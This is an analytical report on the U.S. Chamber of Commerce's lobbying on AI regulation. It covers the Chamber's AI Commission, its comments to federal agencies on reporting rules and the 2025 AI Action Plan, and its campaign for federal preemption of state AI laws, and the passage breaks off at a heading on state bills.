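# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its lobbying on AI regulation

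## The Chamber, its technology centre and its AI Commission

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a private association of American businesses and the largest business lobby in the United States. It was founded in 1912 and is based in Washington. It is not part of the government and does not run the local chambers of commerce across the country, though many of them belong to it. For most of its history it has lobbied on taxes, trade, labour law and regulation in general. In 2019 it adopted a set of principles on artificial intelligence, and since then it has lobbied Congress, federal agencies and state governments on AI rules.

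Much of that lobbying concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. Under the U.S. Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a subject at all. If Congress passed a law on hiring software and preempted the field, a state could no longer enforce a stricter law of its own. Congress can instead choose floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state rules but lets stricter ones stand. A company that wants a single national standard therefore needs field preemption, because states can still exceed a federal floor.

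### Members and money

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) calls itself the world's largest business organisation, with members ranging from small businesses and local chambers to industry associations and large corporations. It has also long said that it represents the interests of three million businesses, but that figure includes firms that belong to state and local chambers and may never have paid the national body anything. The New York Times put the Chamber's actual membership at about 300,000 in 2010, and also reported that nearly half of the $140 million the Chamber received in contributions in 2008 came from 45 donors.

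Those figures are old, and outsiders have little information to update them with because federal law does not require trade associations to publish their donors' names. In June 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) disclosed a gift of $100 million from one individual, the largest in its history. The donor asked for anonymity, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Chamber Reveals $100 Million to Boost Policy, Courts Agenda* (2026), and the Chamber said that none of the money would go to elections or general running costs. The money is for a campaign called the New Fight for Free Enterprise, which covers federal and state policy and the courts, and the announcement does not link the gift to AI.

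The Chamber writes to members of Congress before they vote, and its staff testify at hearings. When an agency proposes a rule or asks the public for information, the Chamber files a comment, a written submission that goes into the agency's record. It also organises coalition letters, which present one request under the names of many trade groups. In August 2026, headlines on its website included opposition to a Senate resolution, comments to a Senate committee on children's online safety, a comment on a Homeland Security rule about work permits, and a coalition letter on climate disclosure. The Chamber also files lawsuits, and it credits its Litigation Center with having "successfully reined in federal regulators". It endorses candidates for federal office whose policies it likes, as in *U.S. Chamber Endorses Rep. French Hill for Arkansas' Second Congressional District* (2026), and buys advertisements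 that praise sitting legislators for particular votes.

### What the lobbying disclosures show about AI

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report every quarter what they spent, on which issues, and through whom. Legis1, a service that compiles these filings, puts the Chamber's spending for 2025 at $71.2 million, more than any other organisation. The National Association of Realtors came second with $55.3 million. Meta spent $30 million and Microsoft $12.9 million. The Chamber spent more in 2024, $76.4 million, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce*, which cites the research group OpenSecrets. Compilers treat amended filings and affiliated bodies differently, so the size of the drop is approximate.

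It is impossible to work out how much of this was spent on AI, because organisations report only one total on the form for all their lobbying in the quarter. They also list the bills and topics they lobbied on, sorted under general headings, and name the lobbyists who worked under each heading. They do not have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill.

The Chamber's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter, signed on April 20, lists AI under at least six headings. Under energy, it lists AI, data centres and their effect on the electricity grid. Under copyright and patents, it lists possible legislation on AI and intellectual property, and under trade, the European Union's AI Act. The Medicare heading includes a bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and AI proposals affecting health care that would create a uniform national framework. Under science, the report lists the Sandbox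 Act and the risk management framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Under the technology heading, which has the most items, the Chamber named the CREATE AI Act, the No Fakes Act, two bills on AI for small businesses, draft legislation on deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud, and "algorithmic issues in employment". It also named the preemption of state AI regulations and the ten-year moratorium on enforcing them that Congress had debated in 2025. Its lobbyists lobbied both houses of Congress and 21 federal agencies and offices on the items under this heading.

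Thirty-one people are listed as lobbyists under technology. They include the Chamber's president, Suzanne Clark, and Rodney Davis, a former Republican congressman who heads its government affairs, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Chamber Is Trying to Get Its Mojo Back* (2025). Of the 31, 28 are also listed under taxes, and most of those under labour law, energy and trade too. The other three, Jordan Crenshaw, Michael Richards and Michael Blanco, are otherwise listed mainly under science, vehicles, drones and transport, so they seem to be the ones whose main job is technology.

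Critics of the Chamber often cite the number of lobbyists it has working on AI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules and opposes blanket preemption, has counted AI lobbyists twice, and the Chamber had the most both times. *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024) counted 81 for the Chamber in 2023, ahead of Intuit with 64 and Microsoft with 60. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted 91 in 2025, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since the later one also searched the filings for mentions of data centres.

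The ranking is probably sound, but the 91 lobbyists are not all AI specialists. Tanglis and O'Grady flagged any lobbying whose disclosure mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and they note that the people they counted lobby on many other issues. Legis1 counts 95 lobbyists on the Chamber's own staff, so 91 is nearly all of them, and AI has become one of the issues they may raise. For example, the trade heading in the 2026 filing has 50 names under it, and the EU's AI Act is one entry in a list that also covers steel tariffs, sanctions on Russia and drug patents.

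### C_TEC and the 2019 principles

The positions those lobbyists argue for come mostly from the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), the Chamber's technology policy arm, which writes most of its AI filings. In 2019, C_TEC and member companies drew up ten AI principles, and the Chamber has kept to the same approach to regulation since. Under these principles, governments should first check whether existing rules already cover a use of AI. Any new rules should be risk-based, meaning stricter for uses that could do more harm, so a system that diagnoses cancer would face stricter requirements than one that recommends films. In other principles, the Chamber asked for public research funding, open government data, free movement of data across borders and respect for international technical standards.

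Such a document is not binding, and because it comes from a trade association, it persuades few people who are not already sympathetic. In January 2022 the Chamber launched its AI Commission, which was meant to carry more outside authority.

### The AI Commission

The Chamber set up the Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation (the AI Commission) to produce "independent, bipartisan recommendations" for policymakers. It published the Commission's report under the same name in March 2023. In the foreword, David Hirschmann, then head of C_TEC, gave three reasons for creating the Commission: the European Union was writing the first AI regulations, China was competing for dominance, and Americans would get the benefits of AI only if they trusted it. The private sector, he wrote, "must be a serious partner in this process".

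Two former members of Congress chaired the AI Commission: John Delaney, a Democrat from Maryland, and Mike Ferguson, a Republican from New Jersey. Of the ten other commissioners, five worked for companies: Rachel Gillum at Salesforce, Jerry Jones at the data firm LiveRamp, Shekar Katuri at Bank of America, Christina Montgomery at IBM and Osonde Osoba at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Three came from think tanks: Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. The other two were academics, Alexandros Dimakis of the University of Texas at Austin and Conrad Tucker of Carnegie Mellon University.

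The commission was bipartisan and included people from outside technology companies, but no commissioner came from a trade union, a civil rights organisation or a consumer group, and none ran a small business. The Chamber said the members came from the private sector, academia and civil society, and by civil society it meant the three think tanks.

The Commission's witnesses came from a wider range of backgrounds than its members. Over a year it held five field hearings, in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington, and took testimony from 87 witnesses, among them executives, academics, government officials and union representatives. It also requested written evidence three times, on how to define AI, how to balance fairness with innovation, and how AI would affect the workforce. In Cleveland the commissioners learned that the Cleveland Clinic had used AI to identify the sickest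 COVID-19 patients so that doctors and nurses could attend to them first. A General Motors executive argued in Austin that transparency about AI promotes innovation. A NATO official in London described how Western governments depend on private companies for military uses of the technology. The testimony that differed most from the rest came from a local union official in Palo Alto, who worried that algorithms would end up controlling workers, rather than that robots would replace them.

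The commissioners drew six findings from this. They said nearly every business and government agency would use AI within 10 to 20 years. Policymakers needed to develop laws and rules for responsible AI, and should treat this as a top priority. The United States was well placed to lead, and had to act to protect its growth, workforce and security. The third finding, the one that attracted attention, begins "A failure to regulate AI will harm the economy". The executive summary includes the line "The time to address these issues is now."

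Reuters described the report as a call for AI regulation and a departure from the Chamber's usual stance against regulation. Thierer praised the report in a piece for R Street, but he was one of the ten commissioners who produced it.

What kind of regulation the commissioners had in mind they set out in five "pillars":

- **Efficiency.** Policymakers should first work out which existing laws apply to AI and enforce them, then fill the gaps.
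- **Neutrality.** Laws should address what AI is used for and what results, not the technology itself, and new ones should come only where needed to fill gaps, protect rights or build public trust.
- **Proportionality.** Where existing law does have a gap, policymakers should try to take a risk-based approach to it.
- **Collegiality.** Federal agencies should coordinate, with each drawing on its expertise in its own sector.
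- **Flexibility.** Governments should encourage non-binding standards and self-regulation, developed jointly with industry, experts and civil society, because statutes go out of date.

Hiring software shows what the second pillar would mean in practice. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. Using such a tool triggers an employer's legal duty to have it audited for bias and to tell applicants about it.

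A legislator who followed the neutrality pillar would start with existing law. Federal law already forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, whether a manager, a paper test or software does the sorting, so an employer whose software screens out qualified women may already be liable. The legislator would then look for gaps in that law. One possible gap is that rejected applicants often cannot tell that software was involved, and so have no reason to complain. A duty to notify them would fill that gap, and the proportionality pillar would limit the duty to important decisions, such as who gets a job. The Commission's approach relies more heavily on someone noticing harm afterwards than the city's, which creates a check before anyone is harmed.

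The commissioners also wrote that a clear legal definition of AI was an important first step towards a regulatory framework, and they reviewed a long series of definitions from NIST, Congress, the OECD and the EU. But a law truly neutral between technologies hardly needs to define AI at all. Definitions matter most to laws like New York City's. Under the rules the city was proposing at the time, a tool counted only if the employer relied on its score alone, gave it more weight than any other factor, or used it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law would not have covered an employer who weighed the score equally with an interview.

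### How much new law the Commission asked for

The AI Commission's pillars and recommendations seem to involve very little new regulation. The efficiency pillar calls for enforcing existing laws. Neutrality and proportionality cover how to write a new law if one proves necessary. Collegiality concerns how agencies work together, and flexibility favours non-binding measures. None of the five pillars includes a new regulator, a licence for developers, compulsory testing of commercial systems or a right for individuals to sue.

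The thirteen recommendations that follow in the Chamber report's executive summary are more concrete, but most concern other subjects. On the workforce, the commissioners wanted better data on how AI affects jobs, AI education in schools and universities, retraining with incentives for employers, and changes to the H-1B visa to bring in skilled foreign workers. On competitiveness, they asked for common frameworks with allies, clearer intellectual property rules, more resources for the patent office and, where appropriate, provisional approval for applications facing long delays.

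The national security recommendations included following existing international norms on AI-enabled weapons, opening investment in AI systems between allies, and spending heavily on ways to test military AI. They also included a call for the United States to drive the development of "laws and codes of conduct" that promote human rights and innovation. This is the closest any of the thirteen recommendations comes to new general legislation, but it does not specify what those laws would require. Only two recommendations, the visa change and a proposal to streamline how the Pentagon buys technology, name Congress as the body that should act. Both would loosen rules without imposing duties on companies that build or use AI.

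The call for regulation had some substance. The commissioners accepted in the report that AI could damage privacy and personal liberties and promote bias, and that existing law might not be enough. A legislator who wanted to fill a specific gap in the law could quote them. But under the report's approach, those who want a new rule must first show that the gap exists.

The Chamber read the report the same way. On May 15, 2023, C_TEC sent it to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee before a hearing on rules for AI. In the covering letter, C_TEC's executive vice president summed it up as "a risk-based approach to using existing law", with a pathway for dealing with gaps (Quaadman, 2023). At the hearing the next day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for more binding law than the Chamber's commission had, suggesting a federal agency that would license the most powerful models. Christina Montgomery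 of IBM, one of the commissioners, also testified and argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology.

Quaadman's letter also bears on the Commission's independence. The report carries a notice that it reflects only the Commission's views, and a footnote adds that the members were not speaking for their employers. But Quaadman wrote that "we commissioned" it, and presented it to the Senate as the Chamber's contribution to the debate. The commissioners may well have written what they believed, but the Chamber set their task and published the result, and their conclusions on regulation were close to the principles C_TEC had issued four years earlier.

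The pillars include no request for Congress to displace state AI laws, but by the first quarter of 2026 the Chamber had lobbyists working on that.

### Whom the Chamber speaks for

Critics have long charged that the Chamber speaks for large companies in the name of small ones. The best evidence is that nearly half its contributions in 2008 came from 45 donors, which gave it a strong reason to keep them happy. The make-up of its AI Commission is further evidence, since the five corporate members came from firms such as IBM and Bank of America. Tanglis and O'Grady class the Chamber among the corporate interests that, by their count, accounted for 82 percent of AI lobbying in 2025.

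The Chamber answers that most of its members are small. For years it has told Congress that more than 96 percent of them have fewer than 100 employees. It can also point to the two small-business AI bills in its 2026 filing, the AI for Main Street Act and the AI-WISE Act, and to surveys in which small firms say they use AI and worry about regulation.

Both sides can be right about their numbers, because an organization can have mostly small members and mostly large funders. Neither fact shows whose wishes prevail when the two groups disagree. They often agree, and a twenty-person firm that screens applicants with purchased software would welcome fewer rules, as would the company that sells the software. But if the software discriminated and somebody had to pay, the small firm would want the law to hold the seller responsible, while the seller would want the user to be liable. The Chamber's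 positions on such questions are better evidence of whom it represents than the size of its membership.

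## What the Chamber asked of federal agencies, including for the 2025 AI Action Plan

The Chamber sets out its positions in most detail in the comments it files with federal agencies. Before an agency makes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires it to publish a draft, name the statute that gives it the power, and let the public comment, often for 30 or 60 days. The agency can then issue a final rule, change the draft or drop it. Officials don't have to follow the comments, but they must answer significant objections in writing. A judge can strike down a rule if they fail to, or if the statute doesn't give them the power they used. Because the Chamber has its own litigation centre, its comments also show the agency what it may have to defend in court.

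Agencies also publish requests for information, often before drafting anything, and have no duty to answer the comments they receive. Many of the Chamber's AI filings respond to these requests.

The Chamber's arguments to agencies follow the 2019 principles and the AI Commission's pillars in preferring existing law to new law and voluntary standards to mandates. In comments on plans for a risk management framework, C_TEC praised NIST for bringing stakeholders together (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2021). The Chamber also objects when an agency applies an old statute to software that the statute does not cover. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) supported the Food and Drug Administration's idea of grading devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong output would matter, but added that the agency should not count software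 as a "device" if it falls outside the legal definition.

### Reports on frontier models

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, report to it every quarter. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), also covered owners of very large computing clusters. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the thresholds as more than 10^26 computing operations for a model, and fast networking with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. At full theoretical speed, a cluster with that minimum capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Companies would report their plans for the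 next six months and then answer the department's questions.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the department relied on the Defense Production Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. The 1950 Act gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) commented on the last day allowed and raised no objection to the legal basis.

The Chamber's objections were practical. It wanted annual reports instead of quarterly ones. It also said its members thought the department had underestimated the work, because engineers, testers, sales forecasters and lawyers would all have to contribute, but it offered no figure of its own. The department's estimate was 5,000 hours a year in total, across no more than 15 companies. The Chamber took this to mean at most 333 hours for each company, but 333 is the minimum, because fewer companies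 sharing the same total would each spend more. Even ten times 333 hours would be less than two people's full-time work for a year, which is not much for a company that can afford to train a model of that size.

Annual reporting would also have left a gap, unless the department changed the six-month window. A company that reported each January would have described its plans only through June, so the government would have learned of a September training run after it had happened. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked for semi-annual or annual reports, and semi-annual reports would have avoided the gap. The Chamber's other requests were easier to grant. It asked whether companies had to keep reporting a cluster they had already reported, and it asked the department to keep the reports secure and exempt them from freedom of information requests.

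Supporters of the rule wanted it to go further. The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* recommends fuller reporting on safety practices and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, also asked for a confidential channel for employees to report concerns. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* cites the danger that AI could help someone develop new pathogens. The group argued that companies would keep taking such risks with society unless the government required safety measures or made clear who was liable.

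The department had not addressed these arguments in a final rule by the time Biden left office. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal his executive order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The SEC and predictive software

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had proposed a broader rule in July 2023, for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive software. One worry was that a trading app could learn which prompts make a customer trade more often, when the broker earns money from each trade. The rule would have required firms to check their software for such conflicts of interest, and to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any that put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. Telling the customer about the conflict, the usual remedy in securities law, would not have been enough.

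The Chamber thought the SEC should have started with roundtables and concept releases, in which an agency describes a problem and collects evidence before it drafts a rule. It asked for both in a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, and later told Congress that the letter was an example of how AI policy should be "empirical and fact-based".

Opponents also objected that the proposal defined the software too widely. The definition took in almost any computational method that predicts or guides investment behaviour, and critics thought a spreadsheet might qualify. Brokers already had to act in their retail customers' best interest under a 2019 rule, and opponents doubted that Congress had given the SEC power to go beyond it in this way. A federal appeals court strengthened their legal argument in June 2024, when it struck down SEC rules on private funds. The court held that one of the provisions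 the SEC was also using for the software proposal protected only retail customers, and the proposal reached well beyond them.

The best argument for the rule was that disclosure works badly when software adapts to each customer. Every customer sees the same notice that "we may profit from your trades," but the app can learn that one person trades after a loss and another late at night. The 2019 standard might cover some of this, but it applies when a broker makes a recommendation, and a flashing button may not count as one.

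The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 under a new chair, along with more than a dozen others issued under Gensler. The Chamber got the outcome it wanted in both cases, but each time an election had put opponents of the rule in charge before the agency finished it.

### Other filings and requests to Congress

| Date | Subject and request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | NIST risk management framework: develop it by consensus with industry | NIST published a voluntary framework in January 2023 |
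| October 2022 | White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: warned that turning it into law could hurt American competitiveness | It remained non-binding |
| November 2022 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into commercial surveillance: leave national privacy rules to Congress | The FTC had proposed no rule by January 2025 |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110: welcomed parts of it, but warned that short deadlines would limit consultation | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
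| Late 2023 | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) draft guidance on agencies' use of AI: commented on the draft, and separately asked Congress to see that government did not impede its own adoption | OMB finalised the guidance in March 2024; the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 |
| October 2026 | FDA paper on generative AI in medical devices: refine the risk grading and keep to the legal definition of a device | The FDA was still gathering views |

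Congress had already instructed NIST to write a voluntary framework, in a law passed in January 2021, so the NIST framework may not be a result of the Chamber's lobbying, even though it looks like the Chamber's clearest success in the table.

Besides asking for less government, the Chamber wrote to Senate leaders in 2023 to propose an Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Emerging Technology, who would coordinate AI policy outside national security. Its testimony to the House listed that office and an inventory of current laws among nine recommendations to Congress. After a bipartisan House task force published its report in December 2024, *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) described the findings as closely aligned with the Chamber's sector-by-sector, risk-based approach.

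The Chamber also wants public money for research. It has lobbied on the CREATE AI Act, which would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in 2024 to give researchers and teachers computing power and data for their experiments, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

### The AI Action Plan, request by request

In February 2025, the new administration asked the public what to put in an AI Action Plan. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) replied on March 14. It repeated its AI Commission's gap-filling formula and mentioned its earlier request for an assistant secretary. The law firm Fisher Phillips sorted the main business submissions by topic. It listed the Chamber among those that wanted rules on how AI is used instead of how it is developed, and among those that wanted federal investment in training workers.

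Fisher Phillips listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and three others as asking for preemption, but not the Chamber. By August, however, the Chamber's Richards (2025) was calling for a "learning period" in which Congress could write a federal framework and avoid a "patchwork" of state laws, so the table below includes that request too. The other column draws on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on July 23.

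| What the Chamber wanted | What the White House planned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A lighter regulatory environment | Ask businesses which federal rules hinder AI, revise or repeal such rules, and review FTC investigations and orders | Adopted |
| Rules on uses of AI, not its development | No licences or general duties for developers, though government would evaluate models for security risks | Adopted |
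| Federal investment in training workers | Retraining and AI skills programmes | Adopted |
| An inventory of existing law, then risk-based rules to fill gaps | A search for rules to remove, with no matching search for gaps | Partly adopted |
| One national standard in place of differing state laws | Take states' AI rules into account when awarding federal money | Partly adopted |
| An Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Emerging Technology | No such post | Absent |

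Richards wrote that the plan contained many of the "core principles" of the Chamber's March submission. In a statement on the day of publication, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the White House for tackling "conflicting state-level laws and activist-driven overreach". The plan did less about state laws than this suggests. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, pointed out that the plan tried to discourage state regulation by attaching conditions to funding but did not explicitly call for preemption.

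None of this shows that the Chamber influenced the plan. The government's collection of comments, published by NITRD, contains 10,068 submissions, and many of the large organisations wanted the same things. Just Security quotes the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asking officials to assess regulatory gaps, write only narrow rules to fill them and take a risk-based approach, which is almost exactly what the Chamber asked for. Seven of the groups on Fisher Phillips's list asked for investment in training.

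The administration had also chosen the plan's general direction before it asked for comments. The executive order that commissioned the plan came out on January 23, seven weeks before the Chamber replied, and the request for comments already listed keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies as an aim. The Chamber filled its letter with approving quotations from Vice President Vance and the order. Because it was endorsing policy the administration had already announced, the agreement between the letter and the plan is hardly surprising. The request for an assistant secretary was the one most clearly the Chamber's own, and the White House left it out of the plan.

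### The list of October 2025

In September 2025, the White House asked businesses which federal rules were hindering them, as the plan had promised. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) replied on October 27 with a 15-page letter containing dozens of items. It wanted banks to be free to test AI that files reports of suspicious transactions, which people now have to review. It also wanted the government to stop requiring steering wheels and other manual controls in self-driving vehicles, and to make it clearer that AI experts qualify for skilled-worker visas. It complained that companies wait 8 to 12 months for the Defense Department to approve cloud products and AI models.

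Some of the Chamber's requests, though perhaps sensible, have little to do with AI, and businesses could have made them at any time in the past twenty years. The Chamber asked the FDA to let drug companies distribute prescribing information and medication guides electronically instead of on paper, and to accept electronic notices in disputes over generic drugs.

Other proposals would change what the law protects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn down an applicant. A complex model may predict defaults well without giving a reason anyone can state. The Chamber proposed an "explainability safe harbor" that would let lenders use such models if they had internal controls over them. It said lenders would still meet the law's transparency requirements, but did not explain what a rejected applicant would learn. The Consumer Financial Protection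 Bureau had taken the opposite view in 2022, telling lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving reasons.

The Chamber went further on discrimination, arguing that claims about AI models should generally require proof that the discrimination was intentional and that the model used information about race, sex or another protected trait. Otherwise, it said, companies could be liable for statistical differences that arise by chance, and would avoid useful and accurate models. But federal employment law has long allowed claims over a test that screens out one group without good business reason, whatever the employer intended. A hiring model can do that without using data on applicants' sex, for example by giving lower scores to people with gaps in employment. In most of its filings the Chamber says existing law already covers harms like this, but the standard it requested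 here would weaken that law.

The Chamber's support for voluntary standards also had limits. It had backed the NIST framework in 2021 but now wanted it revised, partly because state legislators were citing it as a baseline for their own laws. Companies like voluntary standards partly because they can depart from them, which they can't do once a legislature writes the standards into law. The Chamber also asked the White House to formally dissolve the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made under Biden, arguing that it was unclear whether they were enforceable.

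Alongside deregulation, the Chamber asked for more money for agencies' AI expertise, sustained research funding and more openness about how agencies use AI. It also wanted a narrow exemption from criminal law for people who test whether models will produce child sexual abuse material, since these tests may currently be illegal.

The Chamber asked OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, for standard AI contract terms. GSA later drafted a clause, which partly met the request. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had serious objections after GSA revised the clause. They disliked its "unbiased AI principles" and feared that it would exclude open-source AI. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy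 for new contracts*, GSA incorporated some of the comments and issued a policy for immediate use in new contracts, ahead of formal rulemaking.

### Energy, exports and Europe

In the October letter, the Chamber asked for faster environmental reviews, quicker approval of fibre cables on federal land, and a single nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act for data-centre construction. The Action Plan had already recommended the nationwide permit.

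In July 2026 the Chamber backed President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to stop data centres from raising other people's electricity bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wrote in *U.S. Chamber Supports White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge for Data Centers* that the pledge "would require" operators to cover their own electricity costs. However, the pledge is voluntary and non-binding, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026). By then 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed it, but it was unclear whether consumers would save money.

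On exports, the Chamber wants controls that address real security concerns, stay narrow and match those of allied countries. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, was much broader. The big AI companies all urged the new Trump administration to revise it, Fortune (2025) reported, and allied governments also pushed back. The administration rescinded the rule in May 2025 and turned to promoting American technology abroad, a shift that CNAS (2025), a security think tank, traces through to the Action Plan. The Chamber's *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025) responded to a new federal programme to sell complete packages of American AI, from hardware to applications.

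The Chamber has also asked the federal government for help against foreign AI laws. In its October letter, it urged the White House and the U.S. Trade Representative to study foreign rules with "discriminatory thresholds", such as computing power or model size, and to consider trade enforcement against them. The EU's AI Act, which the letter did not name, has such a threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal used the same kind of threshold, set ten times higher, and the Chamber did not complain about it.

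The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems, by up to 16 months for some of them. The Chamber can claim little credit, since European companies including Airbus and Mistral had publicly asked for a delay that summer. By June 2026 the Chamber was campaigning against another European proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act. It argues in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Gamble* (Heiber, Torres and Bradley, 2026) that the law could shut out trusted American suppliers, raise costs and leave Europe's digital systems less resilient.

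## The Chamber's case against state AI laws, bill by bill

The Chamber objects to state AI laws for much the same reason it objects to European ones: they bind companies based elsewhere. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) set out the argument for C_TEC. States define AI differently and impose different duties, and legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025. A company that sells in every state is "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws", wherever it is based. Small firms suffer most because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of lawyers and audits. Crenshaw and Richards call the result a "patchwork" and want Congress to replace it with a single framework.

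The differences among the laws companies have to follow are a better measure of the burden than the number of bills, since most bills never become law.

### How far the rules differ

California and Colorado both have rules for automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that take effect on January 1, 2027. ADMT is software that makes or helps make decisions about matters such as hiring, lending or housing. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for an association of privacy professionals, compares the two states' rules.

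| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data | Any organisation that uses a covered system, including nonprofits |
| Which systems count | Those that decide without real human involvement | Those that materially influence a decision, even if they only assist |
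| Before use | A detailed notice, including how to opt out | A shorter notice, which can be a public one |
| After a refusal | An explanation on request of how the system used the person's data | A plain-language disclosure and a chance to correct wrong data |

California's rules probably wouldn't cover an employer whose recruiters study every application properly before choosing, but Colorado's still could. The Chamber is right that the laws differ, and a company can't just follow the stricter one, because California requires more before the software is used and Colorado requires more after a refusal. But the duties don't contradict each other, so a company can meet both sets with two notices and two procedures.

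The claim about small firms is weaker for California. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the state's new privacy, cybersecurity and ADMT rules would cost small businesses there nearly $16,000 a year, and that 29.2 million small businesses elsewhere would face significant costs to operate in every market. Their example was a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand across state lines. But California exempts businesses that meet none of its three thresholds, and very few coffee shops meet any of them. Colorado would have been a better example because it has no such exemption.

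The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also made a legal argument, telling California's privacy agency that its draft rules placed an "undue and impermissible burden on interstate commerce" and citing the state's own estimate of $1.2 billion in direct costs. Courts read the Constitution as limiting such burdens, but the argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

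### The surveys and the cost model

The Chamber surveys small businesses about technology every year. In 2025 almost 60 percent said they used AI, and 65 percent were concerned that conflicting state and local AI laws would raise litigation and compliance costs. A third said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's, and another fifth would be less likely to use it at all. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) cited the 2026 survey's finding that most small businesses in New York were concerned about a patchwork of AI and privacy laws.

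Crenshaw and Richards quote the 2025 results without the sample size or the questions. Their summary mentions rising costs and conflicting laws, and a survey question that did the same would make worried answers more likely. The owners were also predicting what they would do under rules that mostly had not taken effect, which is weaker evidence than their actual spending. Crenshaw and Richards add that 82 percent of the small firms using AI had hired staff in the previous year, but that may be because growing firms are more likely to buy new software.

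The Chamber estimated the cost to the whole economy if Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205 of 2024, applied in every state. It borrowed its method from the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise think tank that had projected Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 under the law. The Chamber then used a commercial economic model from REMI to extend the effects nationwide.

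It got two results from different assumptions. If the law slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17 percent, the country could lose 92,000 jobs. If it lowered productivity by 1 percent, as the institute projected for Colorado, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. The second job loss is nearly eight times the first, so the size of the estimate depends mostly on whether the 1 percent figure is right. Crenshaw and Richards don't defend that figure or say how much a typical firm would spend to comply with the law.

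The larger estimate also looks odd because it implies about $75,000 of lost GDP for each lost job, roughly half of what the average American worker produces. Employment would therefore fall by a larger percentage than output, so output per worker would rise slightly, even though the scenario begins with lower productivity. That could happen if the job losses were mainly at small firms with low output per worker, but Crenshaw and Richards don't explain it. They also don't mention any offsetting benefits. For example, if an audit showed that a hiring tool was rejecting good candidates, both the candidates and the employer would gain.

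A bigger problem is that the model applies one law everywhere, so it estimates the cost of strict rules, not the cost of rules that differ from state to state. In the model, a federal law as strict as Colorado's would do the same damage, even though every company would face a single standard. To estimate the cost of a patchwork of state laws, economists would have to compare fifty different laws with one law of the same average strictness. The Chamber's numbers support the case against SB 24-205, which Colorado has since repealed, but they do little to show that Congress should displace state laws in general.

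### Four bills in California, New York and Virginia

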